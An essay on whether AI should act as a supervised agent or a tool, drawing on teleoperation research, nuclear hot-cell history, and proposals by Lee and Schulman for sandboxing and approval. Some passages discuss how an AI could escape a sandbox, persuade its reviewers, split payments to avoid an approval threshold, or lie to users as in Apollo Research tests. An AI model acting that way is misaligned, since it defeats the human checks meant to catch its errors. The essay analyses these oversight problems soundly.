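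An experiment by Shoresh and Loewenstein suggests why a weaker partner's help can go to waste. They paired Maia, a chess program trained to play like a person, with Leela, which had learned entirely by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. With evenly matched partners, the team scored well above either one alone. As the researchers replaced Leela with stronger versions, this gain disappeared, whether the chooser was an expert chess program or one trained specially for the job. However, an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies still found a large gain, which means Maia was still suggesting some valuable moves that neither of the other choosers could reliably identify. A firm that keeps a human reviewer beside a much stronger AI could have the same difficulty knowing when to follow the reviewer's advice.

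### Learning by choosing what to try

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just faster, because a system learns better when it can choose what to read, what to test and how long to compute. This matters because if agents were only faster, a patient user could get equally good answers from a tool.

Active learning, in which a system selects the examples it learns from, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a compound breaks down. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand results to find it to within a degree. A system that chooses its own tests can begin at 500 degrees. If the compound survives, the breakdown temperature is higher, so the system tests 750 next. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough. In general, reducing the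 error to a fraction *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* random examples but only about log(1/*ε*) well-chosen ones.

This is an ideal case, because one threshold divides all the results in two. In real experiments the savings are usually smaller. Gwern cites adaptive designs that put more tests where the uncertainty is greatest, which can gain 50% or more over an even split. Gwern also cites medical trials that can stop early once the answer is clear.

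Some skills may be almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of data. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, observes the result and adjusts can make steady progress. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Human records also leave out mistakes that no competent person would make. A program trained only on those records can respond badly to the strange positions that such mistakes produce, whereas one that has explored these positions will have learned how to respond.

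Gwern accepts that systems which make more of their own choices are harder to build and can need far more computing power. He also calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

He also uses "action" very broadly, to include a neural network's choice of which part of a sentence to concentrate on or how long to work on a hard question. Supporters of tools have no reason to object to these choices, since they change nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo played its practice games in a simulation, and Aguirre counts it among the least problematic systems. The chemist could also keep most of the benefit of active learning by running the ten tests that the system proposed. The system would learn just as much from each test but would have to wait for the chemist, so the disadvantage is again time and cost.

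The argument is therefore strongest where a system needs many real-world trials and no good simulation exists, as may be true of running a business or persuading customers. People couldn't run millions of trials by hand, so a developer who required them to would end up with a less capable system. Evidence from current models is needed to judge how much ability depends on this kind of learning.

A tool can also become an agent without anyone deciding to make it one. Google Maps only displays routes, but millions of drivers follow them, which changes the traffic, and the service collects data about their journeys. Gwern assumes that Google also tests variations on its users to increase use of the product. He argues that the service as a whole acts on the world, observes the results and adjusts to increase user traffic and advertising revenue, and he calls it a "secret agent". If he is right,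 Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, is a tool only from the point of view of a single driver.

### Whether an agent can always do as well as a tool

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, and it can also act. It can match the tool by just giving its answer when acting wouldn't help, and do better by acting when it would. This follows because the best choice from a larger set of options can't be worse than the best choice from a smaller set inside it. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must operate long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

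The mathematics is sound, but it concerns the best available choice, which a trained system may not make. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, observe that the rewards used in training usually fail to capture everything the developers intended. Extra options then give a system more ways to score well while doing something its developers would hate. A tool with the same flaw could give bad advice but could not act on it.

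An option can also create risk when nobody uses it. An agent with the password to a company's bank account might rightly make no payments for a year, but all that time the company would have to guard against a malfunction or an intruder taking control of the agent. A tool without the password would give the same advice without that risk. If the company's insurer or customers can't tell whether an agent will restrain itself, they may reasonably pay more for a system that has no means of acting. The proof leaves out these drawbacks, so it can't show that agents are always the better purchase. Eric Drexler, whose work is on Gwern's own reading list, argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

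### Institutions that shed human checks

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues extend the economic argument to society as a whole. They write that as autonomous AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on expensive human checks of its decisions or lose out to competitors. People could then hand influence to AI systems that had never plotted to get it.

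*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a firm with strict human oversight would make investments and manage supplies more slowly than its rivals, perhaps too slowly to compete. The firm would also have to train people for years, while its rivals could copy an AI for the price of the computing. Once workers and employers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in training for it. This could weaken human review even in firms that want to keep it, because fewer people would be skilled enough to do it well.

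Governments have similar reasons to reduce human involvement. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning might fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Rulers may also prefer machines because officials can build up power of their own, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Even dictators have needed their cooperation, which has limited what governments can do to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that states funded by oil tend to be less responsive to taxpayers because they depend on them less. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might also become less responsive to its citizens.

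People in general could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Regulation may not remain a barrier, because companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying against it. AI companies face the same pressure. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may lead them to hand most of their software research to agents, which could make accidents and misuse harder to detect.

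These are forecasts based on incentives, and they depend on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a serious accident or political backlash could disrupt. Bengio and colleagues think governments can also intervene, and want them to be ready to restrict AI's autonomy in important social roles and to hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

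The pressure to remove a human check should depend on who benefits from the check. A company that bears the losses from its own mistakes has good reason to keep a reviewer who prevents more losses than their salary costs, and a rival that drops review may regret it. A soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order mainly benefits other people, and the government that would have to preserve that ability may gain the most from removing it.

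## The case for supervising agents instead of steering them

Supporters of supervision want machines to spend less time waiting for a person, but don't want them to choose their own course. Their position grew out of research by MIT engineers in the 1960s on how someone on Earth might operate a remote arm on the Moon.

### Moving, waiting and looking

According to *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), a signal takes five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back through a relay satellite. An operator on Earth who pushes a handle therefore sees the arm on the Moon respond only after that delay. Continuous steering then works badly, because the operator is correcting errors in an out-of-date picture and tends to overshoot. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) reports that some engineers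 had even assumed a delay would make remote handling impossible.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a simple remote arm that could move in two directions and grip, at delays of zero, 1, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, then tested both simple and complex tasks. Most operators spontaneously adopted the same strategy of making a move, waiting for the picture to show the result, and then moving again. The work took longer, but they could do it even when it required considerable accuracy.

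Operators did this so consistently that Ferrell could use their performance without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one. In its simplest form, the prediction adds the cost of each wait to the original time:

*T* = *t₀* + *N* × (*d* + *r*)

Here *t₀* is the time the task takes without a delay, *N* is the number of waits, *d* is the delay and *r* is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. Suppose a task takes ten seconds without a delay and needs six waits. A one-second delay increases the total to 10 + 6 × 1.2 = 17.2 seconds, and a three-second delay increases it to 10 + 6 × 3.2 = 29.2 seconds, about two-thirds of which the operator spends waiting.

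The operator has to wait more often when the work must be more precise. Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number of waits.

Ferrell's arm was rudimentary, so Black repeated the test with a standard master-slave manipulator, which could move and turn in any direction. Three students who had never used a remote arm practised for four and a half hours. They then stacked one block on another, moved a peg between holes, and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and each student did every version ten times with a delay and ten times without, making 360 trials.

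Black turned off the arm's force feedback and surrounded the students with black drapes, so they had only a television picture to guide them. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, he ran a single videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the scene, and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape, which moved at 7.5 inches a second.

The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay. Black called the round number a coincidence, because a different delay would have produced a different ratio. A five-second task that grows to fifty seconds contains about twelve waits by Ferrell's formula. All three students adopted the move-and-wait strategy, although nobody had suggested it. They crossed open space in large, imprecise moves and then made many small moves to line up the object, so the delay lengthened the precise final stage most.

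The students also had trouble holding the handle still while they waited, since even breathing could shift it. Without force feedback, they sometimes pressed the gripper against the table so hard that it couldn't move sideways. They might go through several rounds of moving and waiting before they discovered the problem.

A later experiment, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested delays with remote surgery in mind. People began alternating between moving and pausing once the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, which preserved their accuracy. When the researchers imposed a pace, accuracy fell substantially, and some people couldn't finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

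### Letting the machine make small decisions

Engineers can reduce how often an operator has to wait for signals to travel to the Moon and back, even though they can't shorten the distance. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, published in IEEE Spectrum, proposed giving the remote machine enough intelligence to make limited decisions itself. The operator would send fewer but larger commands, such as "put A on B", and wait only after each one. They thought the commands should be at least as general as the instructions one would give a very small child.

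The table applies Ferrell's formula to the ten-second task, assuming that larger commands reduce the number of waits from six to two and that the machine works as fast as the person would.

| Delay | Time with six waits | Time with two waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17.2 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 29.2 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 47.2 seconds | 22.4 seconds |

Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct control to be quickest when the delay was short. As the delay grew, they expected the best arrangement to leave more decisions to the machine. They didn't recommend leaving every decision to the machine when the task was open-ended, because it would then need the same goals and abilities as its supervisor.

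The IEEE Spectrum article also shows how much one human decision can help. In its example, a gripper has to move block A to a new position without hitting a wall or block B. The gripper and the two blocks can each be in any of 100 positions, and the gripper can be open or closed, so a computer that searches every arrangement has to check two million. A person can see that block B should move out of the way first, which splits the job into two smaller ones, each with one block to move and 20,000 arrangements. A modern planning program would hardly need this help with two blocks, so a person supervising one has to contribute something else, such as knowledge of what the blocks are for.

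McCandlish tested an early form of supervisory control on a simulated arm. The operator moved a pair of fingers on a computer screen to put a block in a hole. Automatic routines could take over three delicate steps: grasping and lifting the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. The routines reduced the need for close watching more than they saved time. They seemed to have some advantages when direct control was difficult, but operators needed more training to use them.

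Hill and Bliss, of the Stanford Research Institute, found that supervisory control had an advantage with a three-second delay and even with no delay. Sheridan later explained that a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when an object starts to slip or an arm is about to hit something. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, by Brooks and Sheridan, describes a system in which the person handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performed the well-defined parts under supervision.

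In exchange, the supervisor no longer sees or controls many of the steps. While one of McCandlish's routines was running, the computer ignored the operator's direct commands, although the operator could switch the routine off. Operators still tended to want a picture during this time, just to reassure themselves that the routine was doing what they had intended.

A supervisor who relies on reports learns only what the machine's sensors detect and its programmers thought worth reporting. When Black's students trapped the gripper against the table, they could eventually work out what was wrong because they saw that it wasn't moving. A supervisor who had asked only to be told when the job was finished would have had to rely on the machine to detect the fault.

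Sheridan suggested that operators could first try a command on a computer model of the arm. They would change the command if necessary and send it to the real arm only once the simulated result satisfied them. This lets the operator examine a whole plan before anything happens, which some people also now want for AI agents.

### Reviewing proposals and limiting access

With AI agents, the person usually causes the delay. If every step needs approval, the waits add up as they did for Black's students. An obvious remedy is to ask people less often and about larger decisions.

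In 2025, the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a case for supervising agents instead of steering them in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He had been testing Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for permission before running potentially harmful commands. Lee often didn't understand what the agent was asking to do or why. He also got tired of answering, so he gave it blanket permission to run many common commands. This is only one person's experience, but the problem is familiar, and researchers have since studied it in experiments on human approval.

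Lee had more confidence in another safeguard, limiting what the agent could access. Claude Code could reach only the files in its working folder, so it couldn't read his emails or damage his system files. Other coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, ran each copy of the agent on a separate virtual computer. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access the job requires. A new employee, for instance, might get a key to one office but not to the whole building.

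Lee thinks this principle works better with agents than with employees, because an employee does many different jobs in a week and strict limits would keep getting in the way. A company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, give it only the files that task needs, and delete it afterwards. If the agent's steps can't affect anything outside its sandbox, nobody has to approve them.

People still have to decide whether to use what the agent produces. Many software companies already have a process for this, designed to catch human mistakes. They run automatic tests, have an experienced developer review the code, and record every change so that they can reverse it. They may then release the new version to 1% of users before giving it to everyone. Lee expects agents to make this process more thorough by writing more of the tests and leaving programmers more time for review.

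Lee finds a similar pattern of proposal, review and execution outside software. Architects and engineers draw up detailed plans before a company builds a factory, and medical researchers submit their studies to a review board. AI could write the proposals and help people evaluate them. He expects the people who sign off on major decisions to insist on proposals they can understand, because they face financial, professional and legal consequences for mistakes.

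For large decisions, Lee's approach is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, since no plan takes effect until people accept it. But Lee would let agents act freely inside a sandbox while they work on a proposal, and he doesn't require people to carry out the plan themselves. He would also let companies relax the review when little is at stake. A video game start-up might skip formal code review, while a hospital system might test an update for months.

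Lee was responding to Bengio and colleagues' warning that competition could force organisations to cut back on human checks. He points out that banks, drug companies and aircraft makers could already work much faster with less oversight. They accept the delay because a serious mistake would cost them more than they would gain from speed. This is a good reply except where most of the harm falls on other people and regulators don't make the organisation pay for it.

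He also argues that execution almost always happens at the pace of the physical world. An AI might design a factory in five minutes, but builders would still need months or years to construct it. If people spent one week reviewing the plans and construction took 26 weeks, a rival that skipped the review would open its factory in 26 weeks instead of 27, less than 4% sooner.

By Amdahl's law, review adds little to the total time because building is the slowest part of the job. That advantage shrinks if AI speeds up the building too. If robots could finish the factory in four weeks, the same week of review would take up a fifth of the total time. If an agent could write and install a software update in an hour, a week of review would take up nearly all of it.

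Lee's "almost always" is too strong, since trading, software and defence against cyberattacks can move much faster than construction. Sandboxes and reversible changes are more useful in these cases, because people can limit or undo some of the damage without approving every step. Lee's argument about speed is most convincing for big construction projects, where mistakes are also especially hard to undo.

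Lee thinks people would still have something to add even if an AI were a better designer than any person. A chief executive might look at the factory plans and realise she forgot to mention an important goal. A contractor or local official might know something from a private conversation that nobody told the AI about. This is a strong reason to consult people before going ahead, but a weaker reason to expect them to detect a dangerous flaw, because knowing what the factory is for doesn't necessarily help someone understand how its design could fail.

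### An AI that has to ask

Lee's main safeguards don't depend on the AI's cooperation, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests training the AI to restrain itself. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he imagines that the most powerful AI systems are aligned well enough to do basically what people intend. If these systems also outperformed people at nearly every job, there would still be strong economic incentives to let them run companies, and perhaps armies and governments.

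Schulman proposes a "leash". Before taking any consequential action, the AI would have to get approval from a person who understands the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits. The AI might need to teach them some background first, and perhaps quiz them to check that they had understood. Schulman admits that "leash" is a slight misnomer, because the model itself would enforce the rule.

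Suppose an AI that orders a hospital's supplies proposes buying all of one drug from a single manufacturer. With an ordinary approval prompt, a manager might see the expected saving and click "yes". Under Schulman's rule, the AI would also have to explain the risk of depending on one factory. It might then ask the manager how long the hospital's stock would last if that factory closed. A manager who didn't know would have to learn more before approving the change.

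Someone would have to decide which actions count as consequential. Schulman suggests transactions above a certain value and actions that significantly affect a person, such as firing them. The AI could do everything else without asking, so it would interrupt people much less often than an agent that needs approval for each command. But each interruption would take longer. If it took half an hour to explain a decision properly, one person could approve at most 16 in an eight-hour day.

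An AI could also easily get around a simple threshold, even by accident. If it had to ask before spending $10,000, it could make a hundred payments of $9,000 without asking. The rule would have to treat related actions as a single decision, which requires more judgement than checking the size of each payment.

Schulman thinks developers can start on this now and that it is challenging but feasible with current alignment methods. An AI assistant should arguably ask anyway before spending someone's money or giving their password to another website, since asking would help protect them from phishing. Developers could practise on these cases before AI systems make more important decisions.

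But he describes the idea as deeply flawed. One weakness is that people will face great pressure to abandon the leash because it slows things down. He thinks a more serious weakness is that regulators, once involved, will face pressure to forbid AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation did the same, society could lose many of the benefits of AI.

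Companies would want a short list of consequential actions, while workers who feared for their jobs would want a long one. There is no obvious technical way to decide where to draw the line, so some political process would have to do it.

The AI also has to recognise when the rule applies. If training leaves it with a poor sense of what matters to people, it may take a consequential action without realising it should have asked. Lee's approach could help. A bank could refuse any large payment that lacked a code from a named employee, whether or not the AI thought the payment was important. The leash would still be useful for actions nobody had anticipated when setting the AI's permissions.

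### Whether an AI could persuade its reviewers

One reader of Lee's article objected that his methods wouldn't work against a highly capable AI. A sandbox works only if the AI can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the AI can't persuade people to accept its plans. The reader added that the AI could persuade people without lying, simply by producing very good plans. If its first 500 plans all succeeded, a reviewer might reasonably spend less time on the next one, even though that plan could have a disastrous flaw.

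Schulman's leash may be more exposed to this than an ordinary approval prompt, because the AI also teaches the reviewer. It would choose which facts to explain and might write the quiz. A reviewer who understood the AI's account could answer every question correctly even if that account were false or incomplete.

The quiz would be a better safeguard if someone else wrote it, or if another expert argued against the plan. Lee expects many reviewers to use AI agents to evaluate proposals. This could help a great deal if the second system had different weaknesses from the first, but two systems built on the same model might overlook the same fault.

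Lee accepts that AI might deceive people. He discusses experiments in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, gave models conflicting goals and some of the models lied to their users. He replies that organisations have long had to deal with people who pursue their own interests, and that checks similar to those used on people should limit the damage from AI.

The comparison between agents and employees is helpful up to a point. A company can test many copies of an agent before using it and keep a complete record of its actions, which it can't do with employees. But an auditor who investigates a dishonest manager can usually understand the accounts, and a manager who wants to steal a lot of money may need accomplices, who could refuse. A very capable AI might understand its work far better than any auditor. Its copies might also share the same faults, so a second copy would be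 a less reliable check than a second employee.

Near the end of his article, Lee says that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence or in an AI that suddenly becomes far more powerful than humanity. The reader fairly objected that he should have said so at the start, because his argument depends on it. Reviewers can supervise a system more skilled than themselves if they can test its plans another way, such as with a small trial or an expert who doesn't rely on the AI's explanation. Without such a test, their approval provides little protection, and safety depends much more on limiting what the AI can reach. Gradual release helps only with faults that appear early. Giving a new program to 1% of users will probably reveal that it crashes, but not that it fails once everyone depends on it.

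## Nuclear hot cells: why people still work the arms

Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967, but people in nuclear work still mostly move the arms themselves, as they have for more than 75 years, even though the work is slow and takes unusual skill. Human direction could last in AI too if their reasons for doing so also apply there, but the history of hot cells is much less reassuring if those reasons are specific to nuclear work.

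### How Goertz's arms worked

In the late 1940s, Raymond Goertz's group at Argonne built an electric arm that moved in straight lines and had a separate switch for each motion. In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, a talk from around 1960, Goertz explains that the group gave up on this rectilinear design because operators had to work by trial and error. For instance, if they turned the wrist to face the opposite way, the control for twisting the tongs worked backwards.

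The group's master-slave manipulator replaced the switches with a second arm that the operator held. An object can move in three directions and turn in three ways, so the manipulator needed six motions to put a flask anywhere at any angle and a seventh to grip it. A human arm has more than seven, but Goertz considered the others redundant, except those of the extra fingers.

The link between the arms also had to work in both directions. Goertz described handling things as "a series of collisions", because the tongs have to hit an object before they can hold it. An arm that doesn't yield on contact can easily do damage. In the mechanical versions, metal tapes or cables joined the two arms, so a push on the tongs inside the cell also pushed the operator's handle.

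Mechanical arms had to stay fixed to the wall they passed through. To free them, the group put motors in both arms and joined them by wire. Goertz published a description of the force-reflecting motor system in 1952, according to *1954*, a web page about the electric arm that followed two years later. In simplified form, the turning force at each joint is:

*F* = *k* × (*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the angle of the joint on the operator's arm, *b* is the angle of the matching joint on the remote arm, and *k* is the stiffness of the link. The motors apply this force to the remote joint to make it catch up, and an equal and opposite force to the operator's joint. While the remote arm moves freely, the angles nearly match and the operator feels very little. If it hits something, the gap between the angles grows and the handle pushes back harder.

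Goertz found that a springy link made brief forces hard to detect, so he recommended keeping it fairly stiff. Suppose the smallest force an operator notices is 10 units. If the link's stiffness is 10 units per degree, the operator feels an obstacle after moving one degree too far, but at 2 units per degree, only after five degrees.

Engineers at General Electric built a stronger two-armed machine called Handyman, and Mosher and Knowles describe it from experience in *Operator-Machine Relationships in the Manipulator*. Each slave hand could lift 75 pounds. Operators could choose to feel a third, a fifth, a tenth or none of the force, and they preferred a third. This feedback let them guide slender tubes into holes or follow a crank around its circle. Without it, the two arms could strain against each other when holding the same load. The fingers gave no sense of touch and could get caught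 in machinery, so operators still depended on a good view.

The basic design lasted. *Improved electromechanical master-slave manipulator* (Forster, Goertz and colleagues, 1968) describes a later electric arm from Goertz's laboratory with the same seven motions and force feedback. *A Control System for the Fermilab Master-Slave Servo Manipulator* (Ducar, 1977) describes the new controls Ducar designed for the Fermilab particle accelerator's arms, which also had those seven motions and force feedback.

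### What remote work costs

Goertz cited measurements by the Aerospace Medical Laboratory in which jobs took 6 to 10 times as long with his group's Model 8 arms as by hand, averaging about 8. He thought this was optimistic, because the testers had probably chosen jobs that the arms could do, and a hand could do many things that the arms could not do at all. He estimated that the rectilinear arms were about ten times slower again, which implies roughly 80 times as long as by hand. Martin and Hamel later gave a figure of about 500 times as long as by hand for switch-controlled arms without force feedback, so these ratios depend heavily on the job.

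Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured how much longer different jobs took remotely than by hand. Its operators used electric arms and television cameras, and some tasks also required an overhead transporter and other equipment. The table gives the results from Feldman and Hamel (1984), in *The Advancement of Remote Systems Technology*, as multiples of the time by hand.

| Part of the task done with the arms | Experienced operators | Inexperienced operators |
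|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all | 8.3 | 12 |
| Less than 90% | 13 | 27 |
| Less than 70% | 23 | 39 |

The usual figure of eight therefore applies to an experienced operator doing work that best suits the arms. A complete repair, which includes fetching and positioning equipment, could take far longer.

A more recent test found a smaller difference. In *Assessing Tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*, Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues (2022) asked seven people, six of them trained remote operators, to find simulated contamination on a grid of 12 squares in a glovebox, a sealed box in which people normally work through built-in gloves. The task took 96 seconds by hand and 199 seconds with a commercial robot arm.

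The participants made more mistakes with the arm. They hit the floor of the box with the probe about four times per trial and sometimes missed contaminated squares, which never happened by hand. The ratio of about two isn't directly comparable with Goertz's eight, because moving a probe over a flat surface is a simple job and a glovebox already makes hands clumsy.

### Fifty tiles at JET

The most detailed study of how operators spend their time is from the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion plant in England. *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance* (Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) analysed videos of people installing 50 protective wall tiles in 2011. Each tile weighed about 10 kilograms. The operator had to put it in place with two remote arms, fetch a tool, and use the tool to run in and tighten two locating pins and two bolts.

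JET had only three qualified operators, with 33, 12 and 2 months of experience on such work. They installed 40 of the 50 tiles, and a trainee worked on the other 10 under the most experienced operator. The researchers timed every movement, but not the planning, the positioning of the robot or the delivery of parts.

Mishaps took up 30% of the total time. In the longest, a tile wouldn't fit and then a pin jammed. The operators removed the tile, found nothing wrong and succeeded on the next attempt, after losing 28 minutes. The two longest delays began with slight mismatches that someone could have fixed in minutes by adjusting a bolt, but this was hard to discover through cameras and remote arms.

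The study lists 13 delays, and the four longest all happened with the trainee at the controls. Those four account for about 82% of the time lost to the listed delays, so qualified operators would probably lose much less than 30%.

The researchers compared working times, excluding mishaps, for the 40 tiles that the qualified operators installed. The two more experienced operators typically took about 164 seconds per tile, and the newest took 240. The operators spent 51% of this time moving towards things and backing away from them, in many short movements.

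The fastest installation took 111 seconds, compared with an average of 189 across the three operators. If every installation were that fast, the work would take 41% less time. This is a theoretical limit, because some of the variation came from the tiles and not the people. Even the two experienced operators were typically 53 seconds slower than the fastest installation, and Boessenkool and colleagues doubted that more training would help them. They suggested giving operators visual cues and gentle forces on the handles to guide their movements.

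### How far automation has come

Computers have mainly helped operators with parts of the work. Feldman and Hamel's group at Oak Ridge tested software that avoided obstacles and kept a camera pointed at the work. They also wanted robots to change tools, and called this a judicious use of automation.

At La Hague, a French plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, engineers fitted a heavy mechanical manipulator with an electrical link and a computer. The resulting MT200 TAO multiplies the operator's force in the remote arm, so the operator's arm takes less effort to move. It can also record some repetitive tasks and play them back as a robot would. *Remotely controlled manipulators using tele-robotic software provide enhanced efficiency and ergonomy* (2015) describes this playback as very precise and credits the system with better efficiency and lower maintenance costs, but the company that runs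 the plant and the manipulator's manufacturer wrote the paper.

Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority wants to take over half of glovebox operations from human operators by 2030, Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues report. Its first step, due by 2025, was a teleoperation system, so much of the gain may come from letting people do the same work without putting their hands in the gloves. A robotics facility in West Cumbria, the area around the Sellafield nuclear site, has a new immersive environment where specialists can plan decommissioning jobs, according to World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026). This gives human planners a better tool. Boessenkool and colleagues expected maintenance of ITER, the larger fusion plant that will follow JET, to need a person in the loop because the tasks are complex and unpredictable.

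Japan now plans to go further at Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a report in the newspaper Nikkei that the government and the plant's owner, TEPCO, want AI to control robots autonomously. Candidates include drones that survey buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut and remove pipes. The partners intend to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss how to do this.

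The three reactors at Fukushima contain 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of it. In October 2026 the company put a robotic arm into the No. 2 reactor to cut away obstacles and collect images, which should take about half a year, according to *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (nuclear-news, 2026). Large-scale removal should start in the 2037 fiscal year.

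### Why direct control lasted

People probably still work the arms mainly because they have had no better way to do the job. *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports radiation of 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour near the reactor's fuel pool. A worker there would receive 20 millisieverts, a common annual limit, in four to seven hours, so TEPCO lifts the fuel with a remotely controlled crane. Taking eight times as long is a minor drawback if the only alternative is sending in a series of workers who must each leave after a few hours. Feldman and Hamel concluded from 40 years of experience that fully remote plants had worked better than plants designed for people to enter and make repairs.

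Remote arms competed with people in protective suits, and only rarely with machines that could do the job alone. When such machines became available, as with playback at La Hague, plants used them. The engineers on these projects never kept a predictable step manual merely to preserve human control.

Automation also had to be reliable. Feldman and Hamel warned that more sophisticated equipment tends to break down more often, and a broken robot in a hot cell is hard to reach. Ordinary master-slave manipulators failed every 200 to 500 hours, and the group wanted new equipment to run for thousands of hours between failures.

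Automation fell short in large part because the work varies. A dexterous arm lets a plant recover from problems its designers never expected, and the operator can change the plan on the spot. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because JET's operators did the same job 50 times in the study. The full wall had 250 tiles, 25 on each of ten beams. Small misalignments made even this repetitive job unpredictable.

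The small number of tiles also weakened the case for automation. At the experienced operators' usual pace of 164 seconds per tile, installing all 250 would take about 11 and a half hours, barring mishaps. Even a robot that installed them instantly could save only that much time, and engineers might spend weeks programming and testing it. A factory that installed a million tiles would have much more reason to automate. This fits the evidence from La Hague, where computer playback was for repetitive tasks.

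The danger of a serious error is a weaker explanation than it seems, because it is a reason to use whatever makes fewer mistakes, which may not be a person. In the glovebox test, operators, most of them experienced, repeatedly hit the floor with a probe they were supposed to hold above it. Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues want software to keep the probe at a fixed distance. The risk of serious errors is a reason to keep a person in charge when nobody knows how a machine will respond to something unexpected, but it is also a reason for plants to automate the movements that people do badly.

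Public money helped plants afford slow methods. Feldman and Hamel wrote that the designers of early American plants for nuclear weapons material had "presumably unlimited funds". Public bodies still spend heavily on such work. World Nuclear News' *Sellafield selects partners for asset care framework* (2026) reports contracts worth up to £3.6 billion at Sellafield, which is publicly owned. But governments have also paid for automation, including the Oak Ridge research, and Japan's industry ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen in connection with the Fukushima AI project. Public funding therefore allows direct control to continue but is not a reason to prefer it. It was also not the only source of money, since *History of remote operations and robotics in nuclear facilities* (1992) credits both government and the commercial nuclear industry with driving the development of most remote-controlled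 hardware.

Many nuclear operators also have no competitor that could take their business by working faster. One example is Hinkley Point B, a closed power station in England. It has entered an 85-year decommissioning programme that includes up to 70 years of waiting for radioactivity to decay, according to nuclear-news' *New chapter begins in Hinkley Point B decommissioning* (2026).

This explanation has exceptions. Feldman and Hamel say that the early weapons plants were built at "an incredible pace" because of their national importance, and they still relied on human operators. ITER's managers will want to finish maintenance quickly because the plant can't run experiments during it. People kept direct control even when speed mattered, which again suggests that they had no machine good enough to replace them. Having no rivals probably affected how hard they looked for one.

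### Which reasons would apply to general AI

Varied tasks and small volumes would protect people much less from being replaced by general AI than by robots that need a new program for each job. A hot-cell operator has an advantage over such a robot, but a general system is meant to handle unfamiliar work, and its developer can spread the development cost over millions of users. A company might never pay an engineer to automate an unusual task that comes up twice a year, but it could ask an AI agent to do the task at little extra cost.

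These reasons should last longer for physical work. An AI that can write good software may still struggle to free a jammed pin that it sees only through a camera, and it can't safely practise on the real reactor. But these difficulties would keep humans in control only until robots improved, and Japan's plans for Fukushima suggest that the nuclear industry would welcome better robots.

The danger of serious errors would still matter in fields such as medicine and electricity supply. A hospital has good reason to require a doctor's approval while it can't tell how often an AI makes dangerous mistakes. That reason weakens if the AI builds a better record than the doctors. It is also weaker for a company whose errors mainly harm other people, whereas a plant that contaminates its own hot cell has to deal with the problem itself.

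Governments could preserve human direction in some services, such as courts and schools, if they were willing to pay for it. Public funding would do little to preserve it in private firms that have to cover their own costs. Armies have public money but also rivals, so they might still give up human control to gain speed.

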